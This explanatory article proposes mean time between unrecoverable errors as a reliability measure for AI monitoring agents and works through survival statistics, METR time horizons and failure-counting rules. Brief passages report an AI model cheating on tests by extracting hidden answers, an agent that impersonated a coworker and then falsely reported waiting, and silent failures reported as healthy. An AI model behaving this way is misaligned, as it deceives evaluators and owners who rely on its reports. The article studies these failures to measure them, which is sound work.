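# Mean time between unrecoverable errors as a reliability measure for AI monitoring agents that run indefinitely

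## Monitoring agents and the terms needed to measure them

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a browser or a mail program, and take many steps without a person approving each one. A monitoring agent is an AI agent that watches a changing environment and acts when needed, with no set end to its work. For example, an owner might tell one to watch a shared mailbox and report any message that mentions a contract deadline, until further notice. Others watch a market or a server. A monitoring agent is reliable to the extent that it keeps working correctly for a long time. Counting completed tasks, the usual way to score AI agents, does not measure this.

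When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the run ends once the agent has submitted its changes and the tests have passed or failed. A tester can compare two coding agents by giving both the same hundred bugs and counting the fixes. If the mailbox agent has worked for thirty days, correctly reported eleven messages and missed none, it has done well so far, but it has not succeeded, because the instruction still stands and the agent may go wrong on day 31. The same would be true after 300 days.

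*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry information from one session to the next, describes the coding agent's pattern as the normal one, in which developers build and evaluate agents in episodes. In each episode, the agent receives a task, calls its tools, returns an answer and resets. Most of the familiar scores for agents assume an episode that ends, so that someone can mark the finished work.

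### Three kinds of task

A **bounded task**, such as fixing a bug or writing a report, ends when the agent has done the work. The agent can finish sooner by working faster.

A **single-event watch** ends when the agent has responded to a certain event. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, give the example of concert tickets: an agent cannot make them go on sale sooner by reloading the page, so it should wait and act only when the page changes. The agent can fail by missing the event, announcing it too early or giving up. But the task still has an end, and a tester who controls the environment can choose when the event happens and score the agent afterwards.

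A monitoring agent, as defined above, performs an **open-ended watch**, which has no finishing event. After the mailbox agent reports a message, its job is unchanged. Changing "when" to "whenever" in an instruction can turn a single-event watch into an open-ended one, as in "tell me whenever this band puts tickets on sale" instead of "tell me when this band's tickets go on sale." An open-ended watch stops because the agent fails or because of something outside the job, such as the owner switching the agent off or the budget running out.

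Success rates are common for monitoring work too, and they make sense when the watch has an end. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an account of how coding agents have changed the company's own research, gives an autonomous success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs, against 35% for launching them. Each of those watches ends when the training run does. For an open-ended watch, the same percentage would have no definite meaning without a length of time attached. If, for illustration, each watch lasted one day and every day carried the same risk, an agent with a 79% success rate would have about a 19% chance of getting through a week without failing (0.79^7). If each watch instead lasted thirty days, that chance would be about 95%.

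Whether an agent's work is a bounded task or an open-ended watch can depend on how an engineer sets the agent up. A script could start a fresh copy of the mailbox agent every hour, let it read the new messages and shut it down. Each copy would then do a bounded task with an ordinary success rate, although the service as a whole has no end. If the agent keeps notes, however, an error can outlast the hour in which it arose. Ding and colleagues, who define always-on agents by the information they retain and not by whether they run every second, mention a summary written months ago that overrides fresh evidence because it "retrieves more strongly". Similarly, a mailbox agent might note in its first week that a certain sender is unimportant, then miss that sender's deadline in its ninth week. Testing the agent for an hour at a time would probably not reveal this, so it seems more sensible to treat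 hourly copies that share a file of notes as one long run.

### Survival, hazard and runs that have not failed yet

The vocabulary statisticians use to study the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a machine's breakdown, applies to agent runs of this kind with little change. "Failure" here means an unrecoverable error, one after which the agent does not return to correct operation without outside intervention. For example, a mailbox agent fails if it loses its login and keeps reporting that nothing has arrived.

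In an invented example, ten copies of the mailbox agent start on the same day and fail at the end of days 2, 5, 8, 11, 15, 20, 30, 45, 70 and 94. The table groups the failures into periods. Its "operating days" column gives the total days all the copies worked in each period, so a copy that failed on day 2 adds two days to the first row and none to the others.

| Period | Runs working at the start | Failures | Operating days | Failures per operating day | Share not yet failed at the end |
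|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 10 | 3 | 85 | 0.035 | 0.7 |
| Days 11–20 | 7 | 3 | 56 | 0.054 | 0.4 |
| Days 21–30 | 4 | 1 | 40 | 0.025 | 0.3 |
| Days 31–60 | 3 | 1 | 75 | 0.013 | 0.2 |
| Days 61–94 | 2 | 2 | 44 | 0.045 | 0 |

The **survival function**, *S*(*t*) = P(*T* > *t*), is the probability that a run has not failed by time *t*, where *T* is the time at which the run fails. It starts at 1 and never rises. The last column gives estimates of *S*(*t*) at five times, including 0.7 at day 10 and 0.4 at day 20.

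The **hazard rate** at time *t* is the probability that a run which has survived to *t* fails within a short interval after *t*, divided by the length of that interval, as the interval shrinks towards zero. The fifth column gives a rough estimate of it for each period. Three copies failed in the first ten days and three in the next ten, but the hazard rate was higher in the second period because fewer copies remained and they worked fewer days in total. The rate then falls and rises again. With only one or two failures per row, this is most likely noise, and it would be unwise to conclude that the agent becomes safer after a month.

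The two functions contain the same information. Adding up the hazard rate from the start to time *t* gives a total *H*(*t*), and the survival function is *S*(*t*) = exp(−*H*(*t*)). The hazard rate is often more useful to an owner whose agent has already run for a month, since the risk of failure in the first week no longer matters and the owner wants to know the risk from now on.

The **median survival time** is the time by which half of all runs have failed. In the example it is 15 days, when the fifth of the ten copies fails. The **mean survival time** is the average time a run lasts before it fails. The ten copies worked 300 days in total, so the mean is 30 days. It is twice the median because the two copies that lasted longest account for 164 of the 300 days. The mean also equals the area under the entire survival function, so it depends on the far end of the curve, which takes longest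 to observe.

Testers rarely wait for the last copy to fail. Suppose the tester stops on day 40, when seven copies have failed and three are still working. Each of the three is a **right-censored run**, a run whose failure time is known only to be later than the last observation. (The missing part lies on the right of a time axis.) The three copies would have failed on days 45, 70 and 94, but the tester cannot know this on day 40.

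The true mean is 30 days, but the two easiest ways of handling the three copies that had not failed by day 40 both underestimate it. Dropping them gives a mean of 13 days for the remaining seven, and counting them as failures on day 40 gives about 21 days. Both methods leave out some or all of the time the best runs kept working.

Right-censoring is unavoidable when testing an agent that runs indefinitely. A perfect agent would produce only right-censored runs, however long the test. Maldaner and colleagues include 20 tasks in which the awaited event never occurs. An agent passes these tasks if it is still watching when the simulation stops, so in survival analysis each pass is a right-censored run.

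### The 50% time horizon and what it leaves out

The **50% time horizon** is a well-known measure of what AI agents can do without help, from METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit in Berkeley. It is the length of task that an agent completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The figure is given in hours, and a reader new to it could easily mistake it for an agent's survival time.

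METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks. The human time for each of these tasks is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%.

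METR estimates the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Its June 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, and METR does not consider that range reliable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, adds tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which drew on a report in MIT Technology Review.

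The sixteen-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent can run. METR explains in its list of common questions that the horizon is also not the time an AI spends on a task. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a task that takes a person two hours in well under an hour. One of the researchers who developed the measure, writing for METR, puts this first in a list of misreadings and describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

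METR's time horizon can be confused with median survival time because both are the point at which a falling curve reaches one half. A survival function follows runs of one job through elapsed time, while METR's curve compares different jobs, ordered by how long they take people. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was around 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for most of these tasks the result depended on which task it was, and the agent did not start each one with an even chance of success that fell as time passed.

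METR's idea of a long task also excludes most monitoring. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. By the same rule, a month of watching a mailbox looks like a task of a few seconds repeated several thousand times, at least where the agent can judge each message on its own. A high time horizon would then give little assurance that the agent can keep doing this easy task correctly for a very long time.

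This requires a success rate per message far above 50%. Suppose 200 messages arrive each day and the agent has a 99.9% chance of handling each one correctly, independently of the others. It still has about an 18% chance of making at least one mistake each day, and some of those mistakes might be unrecoverable. The time horizon doesn't help at this level of reliability. The same researcher at METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

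METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that they are self-contained and easy to verify, whereas real workplace tasks often connect to one another and their goals may change along the way. An agent that monitors a mailbox for months is likely to face both difficulties. For example, the owner may decide in March that a new client's messages matter more than the old ones, which would make the agent's previously correct behavior wrong.

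METR designed the time horizon to track the difficulty of the work that AI can do, so none of this is a fault in it. An agent with a very long horizon could still lose its place in a mailbox after a week, while a weaker agent might watch the same mailbox for a year. An owner choosing between them needs a single figure in elapsed time. Because the agent's work never finishes, the evidence for that figure will come from runs that end when the agent fails or the tester stops them.

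## Why mean time between failures replaces median survival time

For an agent that its owner restarts after each failure, the most useful single figure is usually the **mean time between failures** (MTBF), the total operating time divided by the number of unrecoverable errors. A mailbox agent that works for a total of 6,000 hours and fails six times has an MTBF of 1,000 hours. The measure comes from the theory of repairable systems, which engineers use for machines that break down and return to service. Success rates and median survival times are more familiar, but an owner can't use either to work out how often the agent will need help.

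### A success rate depends on when the test stops

A monitoring agent's run can end in failure but never in success. If its hazard rate stays above some fixed positive level, however low, the accumulated hazard *H*(*t*) grows without limit, so the probability that the run has not yet failed, exp(−*H*(*t*)), approaches zero. Some runs would never fail if the hazard rate fell fast enough for *H*(*t*) to level off, but this seems unlikely for an agent that reads new messages every day and depends on logins and software that other people change.

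A tester can still report a success rate, but it will be the value of the survival function at the time the test stopped. An agent with a constant hazard of one failure per 1,000 hours would pass about 98% of one-day tests, 85% of one-week tests, 49% of thirty-day tests and 0.02% of one-year tests.

*ReLiveGym* (2026), which tests agents on weeks of replayed real events, includes a run that would have been recorded as a success if the test had stopped after a week. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Haiku model had to deliver a digest every day and could choose how long to sleep between checks. It worked normally for the first week, slept for three weeks, then tried to deliver the remaining digests on the final day.

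Measuring success at several task lengths solves the problem only for work that has an end. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-source models on 396 tasks that would take a human from under five minutes to over two hours. Average credit for the completed parts of a task fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, but from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Khanal and colleagues describe MTBF as a standard engineering tool, but they use task duration in place of time. Each run stops when the agent declares itself finished or reaches a step limit, so their curves don't directly apply to an agent that never finishes.

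### Failures recur, and the mean sets their rate

When a mailbox agent loses its login, the owner normally logs it in again and restarts it. This may happen many times a year, and the owner wants to know how many. The owner can't work this out from the median survival time, because the median would be the same whether the runs that outlast it continued for one more hour or ten more years.

In *The Robust Classical MTBF Test*, Roltsch (2024) contrasts components that fail only once, giving a tester one failure time each, with repairable systems, which fail repeatedly. He traces renewal theory, the mathematics of events that recur after each fresh start, to Alfred Lotka's work on populations in the 1930s, and credits a 1984 book by Harold Ascher and Harry Feingold with using it for repairable systems. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) recommend a similar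 approach for AI. They treat failures that interrupt a system as recurrent events and measure them against exposure, the amount of operation during which a failure could have occurred, in units such as task-hours or tool calls.

Let *μ* be the mean length of a run, and let *N*(*t*) be the number of failures in the first *t* hours of operation, with the agent restarted after each one. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Renewal processes* gives the elementary renewal theorem, which in this notation is:

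E[*N*(*t*)] / *t* → 1/*μ* as *t* → ∞

In other words, the expected number of failures per hour approaches one divided by the mean. The usual conditions, which Kaplan (2025), in *Notes on Renewal Processes*, sets out for a lecture at Yale, are that the intervals between events are independent of one another, have the same distribution and have a finite mean. (If the mean is infinite, the failure rate approaches zero.)

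An agent's runs must be independent and identically distributed, so each restart has to return the agent to its original condition. *An introduction to, wait for it...the Renewal Process* defines a renewal as a return to a state "probabilistically equivalent to the initial state". A mailbox agent that restarts with a misleading note from its previous run does not meet this condition, and neither does an agent whose owner rewrites its instructions after a failure. Roltsch points out that a software fix creates a new configuration, so it would be better to start a new count.

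The theorem follows from the law of large numbers. After *n* failures, the agent has worked for the combined length of *n* runs, which is close to *nμ* when *n* is large, so *t* hours of operation should contain about *t*/*μ* failures. The probability website Random Services makes the argument exact by bounding *t* between the total length of the first *N*(*t*) runs and that of the first *N*(*t*) + 1. Divided by *N*(*t*), both totals approach *μ*, so *t*/*N*(*t*) does too. The long-run failure rate therefore depends only on the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution or the position of its median.

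### Three agents with the same median

The Weibull distribution shows how far the median and the mean can diverge. Its survival function is *S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*η*)^*k*), where *η* sets the time scale and *k* is the shape. The hazard rate rises during a run if *k* is above 1, stays constant if *k* equals 1 and falls if *k* is below 1.

The median is *η*(ln 2)^(1/*k*) and the mean is *η*Γ(1 + 1/*k*), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. For an agent with a median of 100 hours and a shape *k* of 0.5, *η* is about 208 hours. Γ(3) equals 2, so the mean is about 416 hours. The table compares this agent with two others that have the same median, assuming that each runs continuously and restarts as new after every failure.

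| Shape *k* | Hazard rate during a run | Median | Mean | Long-run failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rises | 100 hours | 106 hours | 82 |
| 1 | Constant | 100 hours | 144 hours | 61 |
| 0.5 | Falls | 100 hours | 416 hours | 21 |

The three agents have the same median survival time, so comparing medians would not show an owner that the agent with a rising hazard needs almost four times as many restarts as the agent with a falling one. The difference comes from the runs that last longer than the median. About 11% of the falling-hazard agent's runs last more than 1,000 hours, compared with 0.1% for the constant-hazard agent and practically none for the rising-hazard agent.

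The theorem describes the long run, but a year is long enough here for the rate to give a good approximation. Encyclopedia of Mathematics also gives a more precise result, that the gap between the expected number of failures and *t*/*μ* approaches a constant. For the falling-hazard agent, the gap is about two extra failures, because a new agent begins in its riskiest period. The expected number of failures in its first year is therefore about 23 instead of 21. For the other two agents, the gap is less than half a failure.

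### What an MTBF of 1,000 hours means

If the hazard rate is constant, the MTBF determines the entire survival function, *S*(*t*) = exp(−*t*/MTBF). This is the exponential distribution, the only distribution with a constant failure rate, according to the *Exponential* page of NIST's engineering handbook. The evidence on whether agents fail at a constant rate is mixed.

With an MTBF of 1,000 hours, the chance that a run lasts 1,000 hours is exp(−1), or about 37%. The median run lasts 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693 hours. Ninety percent of runs last at least about 105 hours, which is the solution to exp(−*t*/1,000) = 0.9.

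| Share of runs still working | Time since the start |
|---|---|
| 99% | 10 hours |
| 90% | 105 hours |
| 50% | 693 hours |
| 37% | 1,000 hours |
| 5% | 2,996 hours |

The times in the table are proportional to the MTBF, so they would double for an agent with an MTBF of 2,000 hours. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) gives similar conversions from the median, with the 90% point at about a seventh of the median and the 99% point at about a seventieth. Ord proposed a constant hazard to explain METR's results, so his times are how long a task takes a person, whereas the times in the table are the agent's operating hours.

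A constant hazard also means that an agent's risk of failure doesn't change with age. An agent that has already worked for 1,000 hours has the same 37% chance of working for another 1,000 hours as a new one, so restarting it as a precaution would not make it more reliable.

Failures are much more frequent across a fleet than for a single agent. Fifty agents with an MTBF of 1,000 hours (about six weeks) accumulate 50 hours of operation every hour, so the owner should expect a failure about every 20 hours. If the agents fail independently, the chance of a full day without a failure is about 30% (exp(−24/20)). If they share a cause of failure, such as a mail provider that changes its login page, failures can arrive in bunches at the same average rate.

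### MTBF and mean time to failure

Mean time to failure (MTTF) is easy to confuse with MTBF. The *Standard Guide for General Reliability* (2021), from the US standards organization ASTM, defines MTTF as the mean of first failure times and generally reserves it for items that aren't repaired. MTBF is for repairable systems and includes the first and all later failures. The guide adds that the two are theoretically the same when failures are random, by which it means they occur at a constant rate.

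Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines *mean operating time between failures* (MTBF, 2015) as the "expectation of the duration of the operating time between failures" and restricts it to repairable items. It defines *mean operating time to failure* (MTTF, 2015) as the expected operating time to failure. For a repairable item, that time can begin at a restoration as well as at first use (*operating time to failure*, 2024).

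A tester who starts 100 new copies of an agent and never restarts any of them measures MTTF in ASTM's sense, while an owner who restarts one copy after each of 100 failures measures MTBF. The two figures estimate the same mean if every restart returns the agent to its original condition. But if each restart leaves behind a longer and more confusing file of notes, the MTTF will probably overestimate the owner's MTBF. Calling the result of single-run tests an MTBF therefore assumes that restarts make the agent as good as new, which those tests don't measure.

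Standards also disagree about whether MTBF includes down time, the time between a failure and the return to service. The IEC's definition counts only operating time. *Mean Time Between Failures* in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, reproduces a 2013 technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that defines MTBF as MTTF plus the mean time to restoration. The ISO report calls the conflict with the IEC's definition "very confusing".

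Suppose a mailbox agent works for 1,000 hours on average before failing, and its owner then takes 50 hours to notice and restart it. Its MTBF is 1,000 hours by the IEC's definition and 1,050 by ISO's. Under ISO's definition, a slower owner would make the agent look more reliable, so operating time is the better basis for judging the agent itself. Downtime still matters to anyone who relies on the service, which in this example works about 95% of the time.

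### The case against the mean

In the Weibull example with a falling hazard, over a third of the 416-hour mean comes from operation after the first 1,000 hours, which only 11% of runs reach. A tester who stops every run at 1,000 hours can measure the 100-hour median directly but has to estimate that part of the mean from an assumed distribution. If the assumption is wrong, the mean could be badly wrong. This is probably the best reason to distrust an MTBF when the hazard rate may be changing.

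People also misread the mean as a guaranteed life. ASTM warns that, with random failures, about 63.2% of items fail before the mean. In its example, a component with an MTTF of 10,000 hours has about a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 hours. A 99% chance of lasting that long would require an MTTF of about 99,500 hours. ASTM concludes that nobody should use the mean as a reliability benchmark without calculating the chance of survival at some critical time.

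Misreading MTBF as a lifespan is worse when a tester runs many copies for a short time. If 120 copies of a mailbox agent each work for thirty days and one fails near the end, the MTBF is about 3,600 days, or almost ten years. The test shows that failures were rare in the first month, but it provides no evidence that any copy would last ten years.

Two agents with the same MTBF can also differ in how unevenly their failures arrive. The falling-hazard agent in the example averages about 21 failures a year, with a standard deviation of roughly 10. A constant-hazard agent with the same mean would have a standard deviation of less than 5, which would make repairs easier to plan.

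An MTBF also does not measure how much damage each failure does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) criticizes accuracy for giving the same weight to a formatting error and a deleted file. An MTBF has a similar problem if an agent that quietly stops reporting and an agent that deletes the mailbox each add one failure to the count. A separate MTBF for the most harmful failures may be worth calculating, although a tester will need more operating time to observe enough of them.

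A more basic objection is that an agent's failures may be impossible to count. *MTBF Is Dead When Your Agent Self-Heals* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, argues that MTBF works for hard drives but not for agents that retry and recover silently within one request. In the post's example, the median successful request took 2.7 tool calls instead of the single call its designers intended. This is a good argument against an MTBF that counts every error, but a weaker one against an MTBF that counts only unrecoverable errors, since an agent that retries and carries on correctly has not failed. The tester still has to decide which errors the agent recovered from, which can be difficult.

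### When another measure is the better choice

The main alternatives are the median, the chance of survival to a stated time, the restricted mean survival time and the number of failures per 1,000 hours. The **restricted mean survival time** is the average time that a run works during its first *τ* hours, where *τ* is a chosen time, and it equals the area under the survival function from the start to *τ*. The next table applies all these measures to the three Weibull agents.

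| Measure | Rising hazard | Constant hazard | Falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median survival time | 100 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Chance of surviving 10 hours | 99% | 93% | 80% |
| Chance of surviving 1,000 hours | Almost 0 | 0.1% | 11% |
| Restricted mean to 100 hours | 81 hours | 72 hours | 64 hours |
| Restricted mean to 1,000 hours | 106 hours | 144 hours | 268 hours |
| MTBF | 106 hours | 144 hours | 416 hours |
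| Failures per 1,000 hours | 9.4 | 6.9 | 2.4 |

Median survival time describes a typical run well, especially if the owner plans to retire the agent at its first failure. A few very long runs barely affect it. But a tester may be unable to estimate the median for a reliable agent, because too few runs fail during the test.

The chance of survival to a stated time is a better measure when a particular period matters and nobody can restart the agent during it. For example, an owner might leave a mailbox agent alone during a two-week holiday. With a constant hazard and an MTBF of 1,000 hours, the agent has about a 71% chance of lasting the two weeks. If the hazard might not be constant, running copies for two weeks and counting how many survive would be safer. In the table, the falling-hazard agent has the highest MTBF but is the worst choice for a ten-hour job.

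The restricted mean is useful when a test has a fixed end and the tester doesn't want to guess what would happen afterwards. Researchers already use it for language model agents. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) applied it to a version of the marshmallow test in which the failure time is the first minute when an agent announces that it is eating the marshmallow. The paper credits the measure to work by Irwin in 1949 and by Royston and Parmar in 2013. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) used it to measure the average number of steps before an agent made a claim that ended the episode, with a limit of 20 steps.

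In the earlier example of ten mailbox agents, counting the three surviving copies as failures on day 40 gave an average of about 21 days, which was too low as an estimate of the 30-day mean but is the correct restricted mean for the first 40 days. However, which agent looks best can depend on the choice of *τ*. The rising-hazard agent has the highest restricted mean at 100 hours and the lowest at 1,000.

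Suppose the owner restarts the agent after every failure and after every 100 hours without a failure, and each restart returns it to its initial condition. Half of the runs fail before their planned restart, and the mean run length is the restricted mean to 100 hours. Dividing one half by that mean gives 6.2 failures per 1,000 hours for the rising-hazard agent, 6.9 for the constant-hazard agent and 7.8 for the falling-hazard agent. The rising-hazard agent failed most often without planned restarts but fails least often with them, so an MTBF is incomplete without the restart schedule.

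Failures per 1,000 hours is 1,000 divided by the MTBF, so it carries the same information, but it is easier to use when combining agents because their rates can be added. If one mailbox agent has an MTBF of 100 hours and another has an MTBF of 1,000, together they produce 10 + 1 = 11 failures per 1,000 hours while both run, or one about every 91 hours. Averaging the two MTBFs would give 550 hours, although the pair's combined operating time per failure is only about 182 hours. Chip makers use a similar measure for very rare failures, the FIT rate, which Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* defines as the number of units that fail per billion operating hours.

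The rate is also useful for comparing systems that have operated for different amounts of time. Pan and colleagues calculated how often self-driving cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars did so most often, 224 times, and Zoox's did so 58 times. But Waymo drove much further, so its rate was 0.083 per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox. Pan and colleagues could not make the same comparison for AI agents because no repository of field failures yet records the exposure alongside each failure. For now, the best evidence about a monitoring agent's MTBF will probably come from test runs or the owner's own logs.

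## Deciding what counts as an unrecoverable error and when it happened

Two testers can read the same log of a mailbox agent and report MTBFs that differ by a factor of ten if they disagree about which errors the agent recovered from. To apply the definition of an unrecoverable error, a tester has to decide whose help counts as "outside intervention", how long to wait for a recovery, and how to treat harm that no recovery can undo. Testers should write these rules down before the test, because someone who has seen the results may be tempted to choose rules that favor the agent.

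### Repairs by the agent, its wrapper or its operator

An agent runs inside a wrapper (also called a harness or scaffold), the software that gives it information, carries out its tool calls and may restart it after a crash. If the mailbox agent's login expires, the agent might log in again, the wrapper might renew the login automatically, or the owner might have to type in a new password. *Agent monitoring, management and recovery*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends that software retry after temporary errors, change the prompt or tool for common problems, and use a fallback when an error persists, so that only "genuinely unrecoverable failures" reach a person.

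Suppose a mailbox agent runs for 6,000 hours and makes 60 errors it can't fix itself. The wrapper fixes 54 of them and the owner fixes five. Nobody can fix the remaining one, in which the agent deleted messages that had no backup.

| Errors counted | Number | MTBF |
|---|---|---|
| Those the agent could not fix | 60 | 100 hours |
| Those neither the agent nor the wrapper could fix | 6 | 1,000 hours |
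| Those nobody could fix | 1 | 6,000 hours |

The figure of 1,000 hours is the most useful to an owner, because it gives the average operating time before a person has to step in. A developer who wants to improve the agent itself might prefer the 100-hour figure. A suitable rule is:

An error is unrecoverable if a person has to act before the agent works correctly again, or if nobody can make it work correctly again. An error that the agent or its wrapper repairs automatically does not count as unrecoverable.

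Routine approvals need an exception. If the agent's instructions require it to ask the owner before replying to a client, the owner's answer is part of normal operation.

Under this rule, the MTBF describes an agent and a wrapper together, and it may change if either does. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with three wrappers on command-line coding tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 34% of the tasks with one wrapper and 45% with another.

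### Agents that stop and agents that carry on wrongly

An agent that has stopped running is usually easy to detect, but researchers don't always count the stop as a failure. Zhao and colleagues excluded 1,197 of a possible 5,040 runs that ended abnormally or never finished, mostly because of problems with the infrastructure or the wrapper. This makes sense in a study of how agents behave, but for an owner, a crash is a failure unless the wrapper restarts the agent.

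A wrapper can also make a crash hard to notice. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the logs of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents. In 26 of them, a model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the wrapper then submitted a final answer that no agent had written.

An agent that keeps running but does its job wrongly is harder to detect than one that stops. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different coworker, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A check that tested only whether the agent was active would have missed this failure.

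Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied failures of this kind in a personal assistant that had been running continuously since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs and results sent to its owner through messaging apps. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which part of the system was failing while all the automatic indicators showed it was healthy. The incidents went undetected for 13 hours to 60 days. People found about 70% of them by reading the assistant's output, for example by noticing that a daily analysis had not arrived. The system's 4,286 unit tests found almost none, partly because Wu included only silent failures, and a failure that a test caught at once would not have been silent.

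The 13-hour incident began when the agent wrote "task complete" in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent was using the file for notes, but any text in it switched on a mode in which the model answered every message with a short code meaning that nothing needed attention. Other software removed the code before delivery, so the user received no replies. In another incident, error messages ended up among the notes that a model was supposed to summarize. The model wrote an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the assistant sent it to the user.

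The 60-day incident was a failing backup. The operating system was blocking access to both an external drive and the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. A mailbox agent could fail similarly if it can't open the mailbox and reports that no messages have arrived. Wu elsewhere calls this incident a 60-day investigation, so some of the delay may have been spent looking for the cause after someone had noticed the problem.

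Wu's figures come from one system and may not apply to others. Wu and an AI assistant classified the incidents without independent annotators. An unusually attentive owner could also have raised the share of incidents that people found. The study omits failures still undiscovered when it ended, so the true delays could be longer.

### How long to wait for a recovery

An agent that makes an error may still correct it. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop applications, and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. An agent based on GPT-5 recovered from 66 of 201 errors on web tasks, while three other agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 on computer tasks. In the remaining cases, the agent had not recovered by the end of the recorded run, but some of these agents might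 have recovered with more time.

For a monitoring agent, the tester needs to set a waiting period:

> The agent has failed if it stops, or does its job wrongly, and does not return to correct operation within 24 hours. It has also failed if a person repairs it sooner.

The 24-hour waiting period is only an example. A mailbox owner might accept a day without reports, but someone relying on an agent to watch a server probably would not. A longer waiting period gives the agent more chances to recover, so it can raise the MTBF without any change in the agent's behavior. Counting an early repair as a failure can lower the MTBF, because the agent might have recovered on its own.

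"Correct operation" also needs a test. For each error, Duan and colleagues wrote down what an observer would have to see to conclude the error was gone. For a lost login, the observer might have to see the agent correctly report a new message. They treated repeated failed attempts to fix an error as part of the same error, but counted a new error if the problem returned after a confirmed recovery. Both rules would work well for monitoring agents.

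### Missed events

Suppose the mailbox agent overlooks a contract deadline on Tuesday but handles every message correctly on Wednesday. It recovered without help, so the error doesn't count as unrecoverable, but the owner may have lost the contract. Including every missed event in the MTBF would mean it no longer measures how often the agent needs repair, while leaving them out could make an agent that often misses events look reliable.

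The simplest solution is to count unrecoverable errors and isolated misses separately. An agent that works for 6,000 hours with six unrecoverable errors and twelve isolated misses has an MTBF of 1,000 hours and a mean time between isolated misses of 500 hours. Misses that result from an unrecoverable error should stay out of the second count, since a single lost login might cause an agent to miss fifty messages.

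Some misses that look isolated come from a lasting error. If the agent has recorded in its notes that a sender is unimportant, it will miss that sender's next deadline too. To check for this, the tester can copy the agent with its notes and send the copy similar messages. The difference also matters to the owner. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* points out that people can take over a task if they can identify it as one the agent always fails, but they can't do this when the agent fails unpredictably at the same rate.

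An event is missed if the agent has not reported it by the time a report would stop being useful. Isolated misses belong in a separate count. If the agent would keep missing similar events until a person repaired it, that counts as one unrecoverable error.

Harmful actions need similar treatment. The agent that renamed its account could have returned to its task, but the account would have kept its new name, because restoring an agent's saved state does not undo changes it has made elsewhere. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, argues that the need to detect agent failures in real time depends partly on the stakes and reversibility of the agent's actions. An owner might reasonably decide that certain actions, such as deleting the mailbox, always count as failures, even if the agent works correctly afterwards.

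### Three possible dates for a failure

An unrecoverable error can develop over many steps. Zhao and colleagues recorded three points in each of 1,184 failed runs:

- The **decisive error** is the error that eventually caused the run to fail. It is not necessarily the agent's first error.
- The **lock-in time** is the point after which the agent never correctly recovered.
- The **first observable sign** is the earliest outside evidence that something had gone wrong, if there was any.

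At step 2 of one run, the agent tried to move into a folder containing a code repository. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, it was committed to building a website in the wrong folder. The first sign of the mistake came at step 23, when another command reported that the folder contained no repository.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run. Two people then read the run, checked the evidence and decided on the final labels. They agreed closely on when the decisive error, the lock-in and the first sign occurred (a weighted kappa of at least 0.94 for each, where 1 is perfect agreement). The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at around step 12 and the median first sign at around step 16. Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps.

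The median gap between a decisive error and its lock-in was one step, much less than the difference between the median times of the two events, because the gaps varied widely. About 39% of the errors locked in immediately, while 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps after the error.

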